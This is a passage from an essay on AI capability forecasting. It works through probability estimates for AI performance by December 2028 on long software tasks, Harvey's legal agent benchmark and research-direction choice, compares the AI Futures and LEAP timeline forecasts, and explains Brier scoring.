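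They contrast their position with the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence would remove such bottlenecks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, likewise argues that superintelligent AI would bring far greater changes than the comparison with ordinary technology allows.

More capable AI would shorten some of the delays. Checking takes less work when mistakes are rare or when a second AI finds them. A company has to reorganise less for an agent that can work out how the company operates, and a new company can build its whole process around AI from the start. The jump in Google's AI-written code within 18 months fits this argument, because the tools improved greatly over the same period.

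Licensing and liability depend on legislatures, courts and insurers, which a better model doesn't directly speed up. It can provide better evidence for changing the rules, but gathering that evidence can still take years, for example when a trial follows patients for two years. For licensed work over the next 24 months, Kapoor and colleagues therefore have the stronger case.

Over a longer period, radiology is weaker support for them than it looks. For most of the past decade, hospitals declined to replace doctors with narrow programs that often did worse outside the hospitals where they had been trained. No hospital has yet had to decide what to do about an AI that reads every kind of scan better than its best radiologist, so nobody knows whether the signature rule would last nine years or two once such an AI existed.

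## Three worked forecasts for December 2028

Test scores, trends and typical delays don't add up to a forecast until someone combines them into a probability. One way to do that takes six steps:

1. Write the claim so that strangers could settle it.
2. Take a base rate from comparable cases.
3. Extend the trend under at least two assumptions.
4. Discount for real conditions, if the claim involves them.
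5. State a probability.
6. Say what would change it.

The examples below apply these steps to a month-long software task, a set of legal assignments and the choice of a research group's direction. The data are good for software, patchy for law and almost absent for research. The probabilities are illustrative, and a sensible forecaster could defend quite different ones.

### A month of programming

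> By 31 December 2028, an AI system will complete at least 40 of 50 software tasks, chosen the same way as METR's, that would each take a skilled newcomer about 160 hours. Each task will have complete instructions and an automatic test that the system cannot see. The system will get one attempt at each task, without human help. If nobody has run this evaluation by the deadline, the forecast is void.

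The task lengths can be estimates. Timing three people on every task would take 24,000 hours of skilled work, and a claim that required it would probably never be settled.

The base rate is the earlier estimate that AI passes human performance on about 60% of new, well-known benchmarks within 24 months. It applies only loosely here, because the forecast is about reaching 80% success on month-long tasks, not passing a human score.

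The trend starts from an assumed 80% horizon of 7.3 hours, which is GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of 40 hours divided by 5.5, the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons. An older measurement gives a rough check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Seven months of growth would have raised that to between 6 and 12 hours, depending on the doubling time.

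Getting from 7.3 hours to 160 takes about 4.5 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 160 hours | Date | 80% horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 16 months | April 2028 | 74 hours |
| 4.9 months | 22 months | October 2028 | 40 hours |
| 7 months | 31 months | July 2029 | 24 hours |

AI misses the deadline if the doubling time averages more than about five and a half months. The forecaster has to estimate how likely each doubling time is to get a probability of success. The probabilities in the next table also allow for error in the starting point, since ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

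| Pace over the next two years | Weight | Chance of success at that pace | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months per doubling or faster | 55% | 95% | 52% |
| About 4.9 months | 25% | 65% | 16% |
| About 7 months | 15% | 15% | 2% |
| Progress stalls or developers pause | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The total is about 70%. The weights are guesses, but writing them down lets a critic say which one is wrong.

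This forecast includes no discount for real work, because the claim concerns tasks with full instructions and automatic tests. It still depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. If the same ratio held at 80% success, today's horizon on those tasks would be about 146 hours, and a claim built from them would already be nearly true.

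Redwood Research also estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would delay the forecast date by four to six months, and AI would still meet the deadline. Naam's 33-fold gap would delay it by 18 months, to October 2029. So if the claim were about work that AI companies give their agents, the forecast would depend mostly on which of these two estimates is more accurate.

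A similar forecast shows how much the deadline matters. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) called it unlikely that AI would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks by the start of 2028. At METR's central doubling time, AI would reach that level in about April 2028, so the forecast may yet prove right. The claim above has a deadline almost a year later, which leaves time for more than three further doublings.

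The last column of the first table shows what to watch for. A measured 80% horizon of more than 70 hours in December 2027 would justify raising the probability to about 90%, while one below 25 hours would justify cutting it to 30% or less. If the leading developers agreed to pause, the probability would fall further.

### Legal assignments

Harvey's benchmark is a more realistic test and much harder to extrapolate. Each task gives an agent an instruction and a client's documents, and requires a piece of work that a lawyer could review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task based on a fictional $458 million takeover, in which the agent has to search eight major contracts and other papers for clauses that apply when the company changes owners, then write a memo for the deal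 team and the board.

That memo has to meet 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. If it misses a single criterion, the task counts as failed.

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system will fully pass at least 80% of the 120 private tasks in version 1.1 of the benchmark as run by Vals AI, or in a later version that Vals AI calls comparable. If no such results exist, the forecast is void.

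The 60% base rate is an even looser fit here, because nobody has published a human score to pass. For the trend, a forecaster might start with the two scores that Todd cites: 0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and about 16% for GPT-6.2 in November. That is 16 points in eight months, and a straight line adds another 48 over the next 24:

> 16% + 24 × (16% / 8) = 64%

A logistic curve, which assumes that the odds of success grow by a constant factor, can't start from zero. Starting it from 1% makes the odds 1/99 in March and 16/84 in November, 18.9 times as high. Three more periods of eight months give:

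> odds in November 2028 = (16/84) × 18.9³ ≈ 1,280, or a score of 99.9%

The same two scores therefore put AI either well short of the 80% threshold or far above it.

They also come from different versions of the test. GPT-5.4's 0% is from the first version, which Harvey released on 6 May, after the model came out in March. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 16.25% on version 1.1 and warns that the two versions aren't comparable. Harvey had removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet, which could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. Vals AI had also stopped runs from failing when an agent's working memory overflowed. Some of the rise from zero surely reflects real improvement, but nobody can say how much.

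These were not the best scores either. In Harvey's own first results, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1% in May. Gemini 4 Argon led version 1.1 in November with 27.1%. A straight line through these two scores reaches an impossible 107% by November 2028. It also combines results from different versions of the benchmark.

Comparing models within version 1.1 is fairer but gives no clear trend. OpenAI's score rose from 7.1% with GPT-6 Astra in September to 16.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google's scores fell, with the later Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon at 17.5% and 19.6%, below Argon's 27.1%. With 120 tasks, the standard error of Argon's score is about four points, so chance may explain part of the drop. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest models on the ECI, scored only 5%.

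#### Counting missed criteria

The share of individual criteria met is more informative than the share of perfect assignments. Argon met 96.3% of them. If it missed criteria independently of one another, an average task with n criteria would have a 0.963ⁿ chance of passing, and n would have to be about 35 to give its score of 27.1%. The same calculation for the next five models gives between 30 and 37, so the formula fits them reasonably well. It also shows how much better the work has to get:

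| Tasks fully passed | Criteria met | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Argon) | 96.3% | 37 |
| 50% | 98.0% | 20 |
| 64% | 98.7% | 13 |
| 80% | 99.4% | 6 |

To reach 80%, AI has to make about a sixth as many mistakes as Argon, so mistakes would have to halve every nine or ten months. In the workplace study by Mertens and colleagues, failures halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If mistakes halve every 2.5 years, the score in December 2028 would be about 47%.

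OpenAI's recent models have improved much faster than that. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a separate version of the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra missed 9.4% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, missed 6.2%. At that rate, mistakes halve every three to four months. Almost every assignment would pass by the deadline if the pace lasted, but two models from one developer are weak evidence for a two-year trend.

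Marking errors could keep even perfect work below the 80% threshold. Vals AI uses two language models as judges. If they wrongly failed 1% of criteria, flawless work would pass about 70% of the time (0.99³⁵), and if they wrongly failed 0.5%, it would pass about 84%. Whether AI reaches the threshold may therefore depend as much on the benchmark's quality as on the AI's.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Opus 4.7 cost about $51 per task in May, while Meta's Muse Ember scored 25% in November at 12 cents per task.

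A reasonable probability for the claim is 55%. A best score above 50% on version 1.1 by the end of 2027 would raise it to about 75%. An audit that found many criteria had been wrongly marked as failed would lower it, unless Vals AI corrected the marking and treated the results as comparable.

#### Discounts and the missing lawyers

A claim about legal work that a client could rely on should start from the scores on the Artificial Analysis version, which gives no credit to work with a material hallucination. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 23.8% on the Vals AI version but only 10% on the Artificial Analysis version, where it averaged 0.89 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06, and its score barely changed, from 16.3% to 15%. The two versions also use different judges, so hallucinations may not explain the whole difference.

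Neither version measures how AI compares with lawyers. Vals AI used a control group of lawyers in an earlier study of five legal AI tools on seven tasks, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, but we can't apply that group's scores to different and longer assignments.

Experienced lawyers might score well below 100% on this benchmark. By the formula above, a lawyer who met 97% of the criteria would fully pass only about a third of the tasks, and one who met 96% would do worse than Argon. AI might therefore outscore experienced lawyers before it scores 80%, and could conceivably outscore them already.

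An illustrative estimate is that AI has an 80% chance of outscoring the lawyers if someone runs a fair comparison by the deadline. If there is a 50% chance that someone does, the probability of a published result in AI's favour is 40%.

### A year of research

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system will exist that chooses a year's research direction better than experienced group leaders do. To test this, 150 matched pairs of research groups will work for a year, with one group in each pair following the AI's choice and the other following its leader's. Three years later, judges who do not know which groups followed the AI will compare the results.

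By a standard calculation, if the AI's choice really led to better results in 60% of pairs, a study would need about 150 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. With ten people in each group, that is 3,000 person-years of research. A test of the best system available in December 2028 would produce results at the end of 2032.

There is therefore practically no chance that anyone will demonstrate the ability by the deadline, so the rest of this forecast is about whether AI will have it by then.

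The cases collected earlier include no modern judgement task, so they provide no useful base rate. Laplace's rule with zero successes in zero cases gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%, but that figure is based on no data. There is also no direct trend to extrapolate, because nobody has run even a small version of this test twice.

A proxy can narrow the range a little. Suppose the forecaster gives a 75% chance that AI will match experts at scoring arguments on LMCA by the deadline. They then need two more numbers: the chance that AI chooses directions better than group leaders if it has matched the experts on LMCA, and the chance if it hasn't. With 45% and 5%, the result is:

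> 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.35

The 75% is based on three years of benchmark scores, but there is no comparable evidence for the 45%, which largely determines the answer. Replacing the 45% with 20% lowers the total from 35% to 16%, and replacing it with 70% raises the total to 54%. Raising the chance of parity on LMCA from 75% to certainty increases the total only to 45%. Better data on LMCA would therefore help much less than a study of whether people or models that do well on it also choose good research directions.

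Lifland and colleagues infer AI's research taste from the speed of progress. They took their model of AI progress and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up research as much as METR's report implies. In the median history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The inference is reasonable, because AI that chose experiments badly would have trouble speeding up research so much. But it depends on the estimate of that speed and on the model connecting speed to taste, and faster coding with mediocre taste could produce some of the same acceleration.

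The illustrative 35% should rise if research groups start adopting AI's proposals about as often as their own members', especially if the resulting projects turn out well. It should fall if AI surpasses the experts on LMCA during 2027 but METR's staff still don't want to run the evaluations it designs.

### Two published forecasts that are still open

In the November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research within about a year. Experts on LEAP, the panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median date of 2050 for something that sounds similar. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. The forecasts concern three different milestones:

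| Milestone | What the AI must do | Other conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Be worth more to an AI company than the world's best human researchers without AI | None | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | None | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as LEAP defined it | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; most panellists agree that it exists | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

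AI Futures assumes no deliberate slowdown in its dates. LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls by 2050, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then. Without the condition, the median date would be in the late 2050s.

The 2027 and 2050 dates are far apart partly because they are for different milestones. An AI could take over AI research without being able to do an accountant's or a lawyer's work, so it makes sense to expect the Superhuman AI Researcher before AGI.

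LEAP's extra conditions can't explain most of the gap, though, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI is in one respect harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. It has to beat the top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat someone better than nine in ten professionals. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The extra conditions might add a few years while prices fall and panellists reach a decision, but 20 years would be very hard to justify, particularly as AI that good could help make itself cheaper.

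Using METR's measure in the forecast question removes the problem of definitions. LEAP asked when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. In May, the measured length was 3 hours 6 minutes. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach eight hours about five months after May, and if it doubles every seven months, about ten months after. The median expert's date is about three years later than even the slower trend implies.

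The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 was also too cautious, because AI had nearly reached it by May. The panellists answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so some may have changed their minds.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens once AI speeds up its own development. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Extrapolating self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI handles gives late 2027. The dates are close together but far from independent, because nearly all of them rest on what is happening at one company. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the group's overall judgement.

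Even a correct forecast about long software tasks wouldn't settle whether AI can replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. The 160-hour forecast could come true in April 2028 while AI still needed people to decide what to build.

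*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts much of the same evidence and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. This forecast seems a more defensible reading of one heavily redacted report than calling 2027 likely, and it is far closer to the AI Futures view than to LEAP's.

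The 35% probability for the research claim is lower than either view suggests, partly because the claim covers research in general, and experiments in biology or physics give slower feedback than those in AI. For anyone who accepts the AI Futures forecast, the probability should be well above 50%.

### Scoring a forecast

When the deadline arrives, anyone can grade the forecast with the Brier score, which ForecastBench also uses:

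> Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The 70% forecast for the software claim would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if AI passes the test and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

The squaring discourages exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the chance is 70%. By saying so, they can expect an average score of:

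> 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If they say 90% to sound more confident, they will score 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Their expected score is then 0.25, the same as if they had said 50%.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Comparing forecasters takes dozens of claims, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same advance in AI. It also requires a rule for voiding forecasts, because forecasters could otherwise cancel claims that were going against them. The software and legal forecasts can be scored in January 2029 if the tests exist, but the research forecast can't be scored until the end of 2032.
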